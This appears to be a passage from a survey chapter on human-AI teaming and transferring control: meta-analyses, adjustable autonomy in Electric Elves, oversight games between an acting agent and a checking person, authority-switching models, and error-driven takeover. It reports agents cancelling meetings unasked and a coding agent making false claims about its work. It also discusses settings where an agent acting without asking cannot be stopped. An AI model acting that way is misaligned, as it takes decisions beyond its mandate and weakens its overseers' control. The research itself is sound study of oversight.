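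### Whether combinations beat the better partner

In most experiments, the AI gives advice and the person decides whether to follow it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

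The human-AI combinations did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But they did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures the researchers chose, letting one party do the whole job would usually have been better.

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, in which the AI was equally accurate:

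| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Choosing between their answers well could therefore have raised accuracy considerably in both tasks, but only the people classifying birds could tell whose answer to use.

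*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formalizes this idea by deriving conditions under which a combination outperforms both parties. These conditions depend on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors. Seven clinical case studies also showed what the paper calls a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's habit of correcting it. If this trap is common, better AI advice alone will not produce better teams.

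The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, although the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but this came from only four results and could easily be chance. The review is therefore strong evidence about AI advice but very weak evidence about a planned division of control, including the kind that learning to defer produces. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

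Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback on the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the review included feedback. When Berger and colleagues re-analysed the results, human–AI combinations averaged 0.12 above the better party with feedback and 0.17 below it without, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice. In those cases, combinations showed a clear loss of 0.31 without feedback and an uncertain gain of 0.3 with it.

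Their explanation is plausible, since a person who never sees the right answer cannot learn which explanations to believe. But the result for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 measurements, and none of the experiments compared people with and without feedback. Studies that provide feedback may also differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

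Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 review for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the figures. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, or 0.20 short when outlying experiments were excluded. Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, a factor that had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. This is only tentative evidence for handing over parts of a task instead of having a person check everything, because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests and checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

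### Fixed and adaptive autonomy in a shared office

An AI can also vary how much it decides for itself during a task. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk et al., 2024) compared this with fixed levels of autonomy in a computer game. A person and a robot on opposite sides of a counter unpacked deliveries, filed documents and shelved books. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels, so neither could file anything alone. This avoids the weakness of the burger kitchen, where one cook could make a whole meal. The team earned 5 points for each finished folder or shelved book and 1 for each piece of rubbish put in the bin. They missed a delivery if nobody answered the doorbell in time, and the person could not see the bell when facing away from it.

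The adaptive robot chose its level of autonomy by considering how confident it was, what would happen if the step failed, what it believed the person was doing and could see, whether it or the person was better placed to do the job, and whether its idea required the person to change plans. For example, if it thought the person needed a label but was unsure of the colour, it asked what to do. If it was more confident, it suggested a colour, and if it was highly confident, it brought the label. If the doorbell rang, it asked the person to go if they were better placed, and otherwise answered the door itself. These rules resemble Horvitz's thresholds, but the researchers set them by judgement, with help from a pilot study, instead of calculating them from utilities.

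Fifty people took part, ten with each version of the robot, and each played three eight-minute rounds. They then rated the robot on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Robot's autonomy | What it did on noticing a better next step | Average score | "Helpful" | "Intelligent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ignored it | 206.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | Suggested it and waited for approval | 203.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
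| High | Took it and told the person | 210.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | Varied with the situation | 220.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, which had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were significant and its lead over the highly autonomous robot was worth less than two books. Teams did accept significantly more deliveries with the highly autonomous and adaptive robots than with the other three. Both could answer the door without permission, so this result supports autonomy for urgent, simple jobs more than it supports adaptation.

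Participants' opinions were also mixed. They rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, although only its lead over the robot with no autonomy was significant. They rated it slightly less helpful than the robots with moderate and high autonomy. Participants with the moderately autonomous robot wanted it to sort books and answer the door without asking each time. Most participants with the highly autonomous robot wanted fewer wrong labels, which the researchers had built in deliberately.

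Many participants disliked suggestions that they change their own actions, although they occasionally welcomed one as a reminder. One person complained that when the robot asked them to answer the door, they were already on their way there to shelve a folder. The robot had correctly judged who was nearer but had not worked out what the person was about to do, and with a better model of its partner it would have stayed silent.

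### A game of acting and asking

In the office, people could choose how closely to supervise the robot, but the robot's rules did not account for that choice. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes it in the model. At each step, an already trained agent selects an action and either carries it out or asks. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or check its work. If the agent asks and the person checks, the person can replace the action or shut the agent down. In every other case, the action goes ahead, so a person who wants to check cannot stop an agent that does not ask. Overman and Bayati leave out that power to represent settings where forcing an agent to stop would be impractical or impossible.

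An agent with this much freedom might use it at the person's expense. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it will not. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. If either player alone changes its behaviour, the total reward it can expect changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's expected reward, V, can then be split into Φ and a remainder, U, that depends only on what the other player does:

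V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), where U(agent) depends only on the person's behaviour

V(person) = Φ + U(person), where U(person) depends only on the agent's behaviour

The other condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the person's remainder does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking.

Suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in one situation. The person's behaviour has not changed, so the agent's remainder is the same and the whole gain must come from a rise in Φ. The person's reward includes the same rise, and the person's remainder has not fallen, so the person cannot be worse off.

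This would fail without the ask-burden assumption. If the switch raises Φ by 2, but the person valued the questions for their own sake and loses 3 without them, the person is worse off by 1. The assumption is easy to accept for trivial questions but less safe when questions help the person follow the task, because someone who loses track of it may later have to take over.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The theorem then becomes almost obvious, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati build such a reward from a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking. The hard part is specifying which actions are unsafe and getting the agent to pursue only that reward.

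They also give a bound for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the agent's switch can reduce the person's total reward by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. This bound can be loose. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, it comes to 40. For comparison, the penalties in one of their simulations were 0.1 for asking and 50 for an unsafe step.

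That simulation used a grid where lava had appeared on a route the agent had already learned. The simulated overseer knew only how to avoid the lava and picked a safe step at random. Near the lava, the agent learned to ask and the overseer learned to check, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. In a more realistic test, two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and overseer on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at similar rates. These results show that two learning systems can settle on sensible roles under a shared reward. Overman and Bayati have not yet tested the game with people, who get tired, learn from far fewer examples and may not share the reward.

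The theorem also takes the person's behaviour as given, and that behaviour can make asking pointless. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator cannot see. The move is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead and will probably bring down the stack.

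If the operator knew the robot asked only when it had found a fault, she would stop it, and the team would lose 100 instead of 840. A question is useful only if the person treats it as new information. The difficulty is partly due to the model, in which a question has no content and the operator decides whether to check before she knows the robot has asked. A real robot could report the broken bracket. But people who approve a long series of harmless requests may assume the next one is harmless too, which is a concern with the approval requests of current AI agents.

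### When the person does not answer

Unlike Tong's operator, people in the office experiment often did not respond to the robot. The robot with low autonomy asked 2,181 questions in 30 rounds, about one every seven seconds, and people reacted to only 27% of them. Participants said they often missed its messages because they were busy with their own part of the task. Some were also reluctant to move a hand from the keyboard to the mouse to reply.

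Horvitz's utilities for asking account for such silence only if the designer includes it. In the calendar example, suppose that the assistant waits if its question goes unanswered. That outcome has a utility of 0.4 if the person wanted the entry and 0.7 if they did not, because the question still interrupted them. Asking is then never the best choice if the person answers less than about 38% of the time. At the office robot's response rate of 27%, the assistant should either act or stay quiet.

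LookOut dropped its question if the user did not answer. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if it heard the user say something like "hmmm". Dropping the question was suitable for a calendar because the user could still make the appointment later.

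A rule that compares acting, asking and waiting at a single moment would not suit the doorbell example, because it cannot account for later choices. If the robot asks what to do about the bell and gets no answer, it has to decide again, with less time left, whether to ask once more, answer the door itself or let the delivery go. It therefore needs to plan, before asking, what it will do if the question fails.

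## Planning transfers of control when the other party may not respond

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system of software agents that a research group at the University of Southern California used around 2000. The group learned from it what happens when agents ask people for decisions without a plan for getting no reply. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, ordered lunch, and put the user forward to give research talks. Friday contacted people through a window on their workstation, a mobile phone or a handheld Palm computer.

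The agents' hardest and most frequent decision was whether a user would arrive at a meeting on time. Users generally knew this better than their agents did, but they moved around and often answered late, and everyone else invited depended on the answer.

### How the first method failed

The first version of Friday learned from its user's choices. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should decide such cases alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into two decision trees, one for what to do and one for who should decide. If the second tree assigned the decision to the user, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room without news.

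The researchers added a time-out, so that Friday decided for itself if it got no reply within five minutes. This helped, but once the agents ran day and night they made some serious mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. It also volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

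The time-out had replaced one rigid rule with another. It returned control to the agent no matter how bad the agent's decision was likely to be, even when a short postponement would have given the user time to reply. The 50 postponements happened because the agent did not plan ahead. Each was reasonable by itself, but one long delay would have annoyed people less.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

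Adjustable autonomy is an agent's changing of its own level of autonomy by transferring decisions to others or to itself. Scerri and colleagues proposed that an agent should do this with a transfer-of-control strategy, which is a planned, conditional sequence of handovers and changes to the team's schedule for one decision. They write each strategy as a string of letters:

- A: the agent makes the decision.
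- H: the agent gives the decision to the human.
- D: the agent changes the team's schedule to buy time, for example by postponing the meeting.

The agent works through the string from left to right and stops as soon as somebody decides. A number in brackets gives the longest time it will wait. In this notation, the original method was H and the version with the time-out was H(5)A. An agent following HDHA asks the human, postpones the meeting if it gets no reply, asks again, and decides for itself if there is still no reply.

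To compare strategies, the researchers calculate each one's expected utility from four elements. The first is decision quality, EQ(t), which reflects how likely a party is to decide well at time t and how much harm its mistakes would do. The second is the distribution of response times, P(t). The third is the miscoordination cost, W(t), the loss to the team from still having no decision at time t. The fourth is the schedule change, which carries a penalty but gains the team a certain amount of time.

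A decision at time t is worth EQ(t) − W(t). The expected utility of a strategy averages this over all the times at which a decision might come. For HA, where the agent takes control back at time T, it is:

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The integral covers cases in which the human replies in time, and the other term covers the rest. A postponement moves the team back along the cost curve. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the cost of indecision falls to what it was 15 minutes earlier, but the delay adds its own cost immediately.

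Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a Palm, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. The researchers assume that a person who has not yet replied is equally likely to reply in the next minute no matter how much time has passed. On that assumption, a user at a workstation has a 63% chance of answering before a five-minute time-out, but a user with a Palm has only an 8% chance. H(5)A was therefore nearly the same as A for anyone away from their desk.

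### A worked example

Suppose a human decision is worth 10, an agent decision 6 and a missed deadline −12. The person has a 70% chance of replying in time. A postponement subtracts 2 from the outcome's value, and the person then replies in 80% of the cases where they had not replied before.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| H | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−12) | 3.4 |
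| HA | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 | 8.8 |
| HDHA | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) | 9.16 |

Although the human makes better decisions, H is worse than A because the team misses the deadline three times in ten. The human would have to reply in time in about 82% of cases for H to match A. HA removes this risk because the agent makes a decision of modest value when the human doesn't reply in time.

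Postponing the decision adds a little more value. If the person doesn't respond at first, the agent can decide at once, which is worth 6, or postpone and ask again, which is worth 9.2 minus the loss from the delay. Postponing is therefore better only if that loss is below a limit of 3.2, which is the chance of a reply (0.8) times the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's (4). If the chance of a reply after a delay were only 40%, the limit would fall to 1.6 and HA would be the better choice.

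Falling back on the agent is useful only if the agent's decision is tolerable. Suppose the agent might cancel a meeting with the division director, so that its decision has an expected utility of −20. HA then has an expected utility of 1, which is worse than waiting for the human and risking the deadline. HDH, which postpones the meeting and never returns control to the agent, is the best of these strategies, with an expected utility of 8.08. H(5)A did badly in such cases because it always ended by giving the agent control.

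Scerri and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent should eventually take control back if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the human's advantage in decision quality. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, the agent faces the same choice each minute, so if it was right to ask, it should keep waiting. In their main example, postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person who hardly ever replies is unlikely to do so in the extra time, and one who replies quickly doesn't need it.

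The best number of postponements depends on the situation. In the worked example, a second postponement with the same penalty and the same chance of a reply would raise the expected utility only from 9.16 to about 9.23. If the second delay annoyed people more than the first and carried a penalty of 4, the agent should make the decision itself rather than postpone again.

### How the agent selects a strategy

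In a real office, the probabilities change when the user leaves their desk or the meeting gets closer. The researchers therefore modelled each meeting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is like the POMDP introduced earlier except that the agent can observe the current state. The state included the time, the user's location, any reply from the user, and whether the team had already moved the meeting. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. It could not observe the user's intentions, so it used their location as a clue, since somebody who is still away from the department shortly before a meeting will probably be late.

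The MDP gives a probability and a reward for each result of each action. An algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action in every state, in effect by working backwards from the deadline. In the worked example, the agent's own decision after a second silence is worth 6. Just before the second request, the position is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, or 9.2. Postponing after the first silence is therefore worth 7.2, more than deciding at once. At the start, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.2, or 9.16, so the agent should ask. Nobody has to list the possible strategies in advance, because choosing the best action at each step produces HDHA.

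The result is a policy, a table of the best action for each state. Friday's policy covered 2,800 states per meeting, so Friday could switch to a different action when its user walked from the office to the meeting room. The rewards penalized each further delay more heavily and gave the fourth an infinite penalty, which ruled out another series of 50 delays.

The researchers also used rough estimates for the Elves to calculate the expected utility of some simple strategies, and compared the strategies with what the MDP selected for a user who stayed in one place.

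| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA | Strategy selected by the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

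The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. H alone scored between −277 and about −2 × 10¹⁷ because the calculation assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. These low scores are why the MDP always ended with the agent in control.

The researchers call the match between the two methods almost exact, apart from postponements at the start of a strategy. That is a generous exception, since the MDP began with two postponements in four of the six cases. Both methods also implement the same model, so their close agreement is more a check on the software than evidence about people.

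### Seven months of meetings

Ten people used the new version heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of all meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, no agent repeated the earlier serious mistakes, and the remaining errors were typically requests made a few minutes too early. Members of the group sent very few emails about delays.

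The agents also auctioned the slots for research talks. They collected bids showing who was able and willing to speak, then had to decide whether to close the auction, wait for more bids or leave the choice to the team leader. Agents chose the speaker for five of the seven talks. Conditions varied so little between auctions that one strategy, HA, would suffice for all of them, so the researchers replaced the MDP code with three lines of code. When they replayed three auctions from the logs, the three-line version closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time remaining, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the MDP.

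Seven months of daily use is unusually long for research on human-AI teams, but the designers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting, so part of the improvement may have come from people learning to avoid the agents' mistakes. Some also felt they had less privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page.

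The agents also treated each decision separately. A person who receives five requests at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, but the model did not account for this. An agent also could not wait to see whether someone else's agent was about to postpone the same meeting. Finally, the model treated users' replies about when they would arrive as always correct.

### When agents ask more and when they ask less

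To see how the rewards affected autonomy, the researchers recalculated the policy many times with different penalties for schedule changes and counted the states in which Friday would ask. Friday acted more autonomously when the penalty was very low or very high, and asked most often when it was in between.

When changes caused little disruption, a wrong postponement did little harm, so the agent could decide alone. When they were very disruptive, postponing was almost never right, and the agent could rule it out without help. In the middle range, a mistake mattered and the right choice was unclear. The harm from keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect for a slightly different reason. Mistakes were harmless when it was low, but when it was high, the agent could not risk a slow reply and acted even though its decision might be poor.

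A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will consult people more as the stakes rise. But this finding comes from counting entries in computed policies, where rare states count as much as common ones, rather than from observing how often Friday asked.

The policies changed little when the researchers slightly altered the costs used in the real system. With other values, small changes sometimes had large effects, especially changes to the estimated value of a meeting without the user. A team applying the method elsewhere would need to check how sensitive its own policy was to such changes.

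The researchers also generated random teams with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In about 70% of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. If waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. If the harm from waiting grew quickly, the best strategy usually gave that party a brief chance to decide and then returned control to the agent. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these extremes.

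The transfer-of-control model reproduces the shape of results from an earlier experiment by Michael Goodrich and colleagues. They tested four ways of controlling robots remotely and found that the more autonomous a robot was, the less its performance suffered when the operator neglected it. However, Scerri and colleagues made the comparison after the experiment and chose how to represent each type of robot, so it was an easier test than predicting the results in advance.

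### Rules that users could impose

Some users wanted firmer control over their agents than costs alone could give, so the researchers let them add safety constraints that forbade or required particular states or actions. Some users prohibited their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user who always made the decision when in the office could forbid Friday from doing anything but asking while they were there.

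The agent worked backwards from each prohibition. If every action in some state was forbidden, that state became forbidden too, and so did any earlier action that might lead to it. Prohibitions took priority over requirements, and both took priority over expected utility. The agent could detect conflicts between constraints and notify the user.

Ten constraints collected from all the users removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%. They still left many possible strategies, so users could not have replaced the planner by writing rules.

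The researchers prove that the algorithm respects every constraint whenever some policy can. The guarantee covers only the agent's model, so it fails if something happens that the model treats as impossible. A constraint can also bring back the original problem. If a user forbids Friday from acting alone just before a meeting and then doesn't answer, colleagues may again be left waiting.

### Retaining, overriding and handing off control

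A person can also take control without waiting for a request, as a driver does by grabbing the wheel. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models this as a cooperative game in which a human and a machine take turns controlling a system and try to minimise the same total cost. At each step, either can do nothing or try to change who is in control. If the human has control, it passes to the machine only when both agree. If the machine has control, the human can try to override it and succeeds with probability p, which represents how likely the human is to intervene. If the machine offers control at the same moment, the transfer always succeeds.

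Taking part in a transfer imposes a loss of h on the human, for instance in attention, and a loss of a on the machine. Let Δ be the expected future loss under the machine's control minus the expected future loss under the human's, and let p be the probability that an attempted override succeeds. An attempted override reduces the expected future loss by pΔ but adds h, so it is better than doing nothing if Δ is greater than h/p. An agreed handoff reduces the expected future loss by Δ but adds h + a, so it is better than an override if (1 − p)Δ is greater than a.

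Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, turn this into a theorem with three outcomes when the machine has control:

- **Retained control:** the machine continues if Δ is below h/p.
- **Human override:** the human takes over without the machine's agreement if Δ is between h/p and a/(1 − p).
- **Agreed handoff:** both act to transfer control in the remaining cases.

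For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they derive formulas that a computer can solve in advance. In their example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2. When p is 0.7, the machine keeps control if Δ is below about 0.43, the human overrides it if Δ is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the two agree on a handoff if Δ is higher. An override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here.

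The rule works less well for a person who seldom intervenes. With a p of 0.3, it leaves the machine in control until Δ reaches 1.0. But an agreed handoff costs only 0.5, so at a Δ of 0.8 it would save the team 0.3. Neither party gains by acting alone. The human's attempt would save 0.24 on average and cost 0.3, while an offer that the human ignored would cost the machine 0.2 and achieve nothing. Doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium but not the best outcome for the team, despite the theorem's claim of optimality. A better rule would have the machine offer control at a Δ of 0.5 and ensure that the human was ready to accept.

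The researchers tested their rule on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that had to descend to a set height. Over 1,000 simulated flights, the average cost was 40.5 with the switching rule, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the aircraft was too far off target, did worst at 55.3 because it ignored the cost of switching and the human's availability. The switching rule's average cost was 6% lower than with constant human control and 11% lower than with constant machine control, although the paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%. The "human" was a second control program with a known, preset p, so the result provides little evidence about people. The model also assumes that a person controls the system as well immediately after taking over as they do later,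 which is doubtful for someone who has not been following.

In practice, the machine would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest using the proportion of past opportunities in which the person intervened, or a running average that gives more weight to recent behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the machine should not rely on an override and might alert the person instead. However, a low estimate could reflect satisfaction rather than inattention, because someone who watches a reliable machine closely and never needs to step in would have the same record as someone who was asleep.

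The 2025 paper also considers partners whose goals differ, using a potential game as Overman and Bayati did for an agent that chooses whether to act or ask. When the human is in control, this works only if both parties agree on how much better or worse the future would be if the machine took over. They may disagree about other costs, but they are probably most likely to disagree about this one. This version also sets p to 1, because Banik and Hovakimyan assume that a person whose goals matched the machine's would always intervene when needed. That seems wrong, since people can share a goal completely and still fail to act in time.

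### Recent errors as a reason to take over

In the takeover games, the machine's future performance depends on the state of the system, not on how many mistakes it has made recently. With language-model agents, one mistake may lead to another because the agent keeps working from its own false claims. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already inspected a file that contained it.

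They represent this risk with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. They distinguish state errors, such as a false claim about a file, from action errors, such as an invalid command. The expected rate of errors of type i at time t is:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + the sum of φᵢⱼ(t − s) over all past errors

Here μᵢ is the background rate, and φᵢⱼ is the amount that an error of type j at time s still adds to the rate at time t. In an invented example with one type of error, the background rate is 0.1 errors per hour, and each error adds 0.5, an amount that halves every hour. The rate rises to 0.6 after one error and to 0.85 if another follows an hour later. After three more hours without errors, it falls to about 0.19. A supervisor might take over at 0.85 and return control at 0.19, even if the work looked equally good at both moments.

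#### Results from recorded agents

Yan and colleagues first used records of real agents to test whether past errors help predict later ones. They labelled errors in 163 coding sessions from the AgentLogs collection, fitted their models to some of the sessions, and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. They also analysed 950 runs from ODCV-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting aims and constraints. These runs contained 9,017 decisions, of which 270 were failures.

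In both AgentLogs and ODCV-Bench, a model that included the history of errors predicted better than the same model without it. Including the history improved log likelihood, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, by 10.0 for the timing of errors in AgentLogs (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) and by 4.2 per 1,000 decisions in ODCV-Bench (1.9 to 7.0). The ODCV-Bench gain is small, since on average the better model gave about 0.4% more probability to what happened at each decision.

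Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They selected the AgentLogs sessions, their labels are provisional, and they tried other versions of the model before choosing this one. Better prediction also doesn't prove that errors cause further errors. Mistakes may cluster because some parts of a task are hard, even though the models allowed for some differences in context. Either explanation could justify closer attention after a mistake, but if difficulty is the cause, correcting the first error would do less to prevent the next.

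#### Results from simulated control

The second part of the work uses only simulations to study when to take over. The simulated project could run in two modes. In one, a human directed the work with AI help and chose how carefully to check it. In the other, the AI worked alone. Errors made further errors more likely, and the researchers assumed that checking weakened this effect. A reinforcement-learning program learned how much to check and when to switch modes, using a record of errors that gave less weight to older ones.

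The table gives the project's overall score, which combines quality, risk and cost. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | AI in control at start | Human in control at start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching with error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without error history | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Human always in control | – | −96.0 |

Learned switching with the error history did best from both starting points. Without the history, learned switching did worse than leaving the human in control throughout. The history did not help two other learning algorithms, so the benefit depends partly on how the program learns. The program without the history still received the total number of errors, which suggests that the benefit came from their timing.

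When the AI started in control, clustered errors favoured takeover by the human. The human's share of time in control rose from 0.9% to 46.4% and then 73.6% as the researchers increased the tendency of errors to cause more errors from half its normal strength to one and a half times. The cost of human work mattered just as much. Raising its fixed part from 75% to 125% of the normal level cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organisation that underestimated the harm from errors, or overestimated the cost of its staff, would therefore leave the AI in control for too long.

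The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every error promptly. But a false claim often goes unnoticed until something built on it fails, and by then the recorded history may look reassuring. The program also sets the rate of takeovers rather than their exact timing. A rate of two per hour, for example, means an average wait of half an hour. Yan and colleagues point out that this suits long-term allocation of supervision but not emergencies, which may need a separate, immediate override.

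## Returning control to a person who has not been following

A driver who has been reading a newspaper needs time to take back control of the car. The automation has to detect that it is near a limit and warn the driver, who then has to look up, work out what is happening, act, and bring the car back under steady control. Any of these steps can fail, and a delay in one leaves less time for the rest. Yet rules for switching control often treat the person as fully capable from the moment they take over.

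In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People were slower to decide for themselves after the failure, and this slowing was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation.

### What pilots could not see

Airline pilots faced these problems before drivers did. One is mode confusion, in which a person does not know which mode an automated system is in or what that mode will do. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the most advanced flight-deck automation often left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. The crew of Asiana Flight 214, for example, did not notice that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their airspeed.

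A person who has not been following can do harm by taking over, for instance by counteracting a correction that the automation is still making. They can also fail to take over, as the Asiana crew did.

Wing icing shows how automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up unevenly, one wing loses lift and the aircraft tends to roll. The autopilot counteracts the roll, so the aircraft keeps flying normally and the crew, whose hands are off the controls, feel nothing. The ice continues to build until the autopilot can no longer correct for it and disconnects. The crew then take over an aircraft that already needs a large correction, with no chance to have learned how large. Klein and colleagues call this a "bumpy transfer of control".

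Comair Flight 3272, a turboprop, crashed near Detroit in January 1997, killing all 29 people on board. Ice was rolling the aircraft to the left while the autopilot steered against it. The autopilot disconnected automatically when the bank passed about 45 degrees, and the crew never regained control. Pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the control wheel.

### Why fixed alarms come too early or too late

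Designers usually respond to such cases by adding an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Suppose an autopilot can apply at most 10 units of correction and an alarm sounds at 8. If ice increases the correction needed by one unit a minute, the crew get two minutes' warning, which is ample, but at one unit a second they get only two seconds. Lowering the threshold to 4 would give them six seconds, but many harmless gusts would also set off the alarm, and crews would learn to ignore it.

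No single alarm threshold solves this, because the amount of correction doesn't reliably show how much time is left. A better rule would compare the estimated time remaining with the time this crew needs, which depends on what they are doing and what they have already noticed. The alarm would therefore need a model of its users. A simpler improvement is to show the correction continuously, much as a human co-pilot who had to keep turning the wheel to the right would mention it long before the wheel reached its limit.

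Cars add a further difficulty because the automation often reaches its limit just as the driving becomes hard. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers, 12 of whom drove Teslas. One said the car would hand back control when lane markings disappeared at roadworks. Another said that on country roads it would hand back control at a right-angle bend, taken fairly fast, because it could not see around the corner. In both cases, the condition the car could not handle also made the driver's task harder. Without a map of the bend or advance notice of the roadworks, the car could hardly have given much more warning.

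Sometimes the car does not detect that it has reached its limit. One driver was passing through a construction site where the painted line ran up against a concrete barrier and in places under it, and he had to grab the wheel and steer away. An alarm triggered by lost lane markings might not have sounded, because the line was still there.

### Unexplained and accidental handoffs

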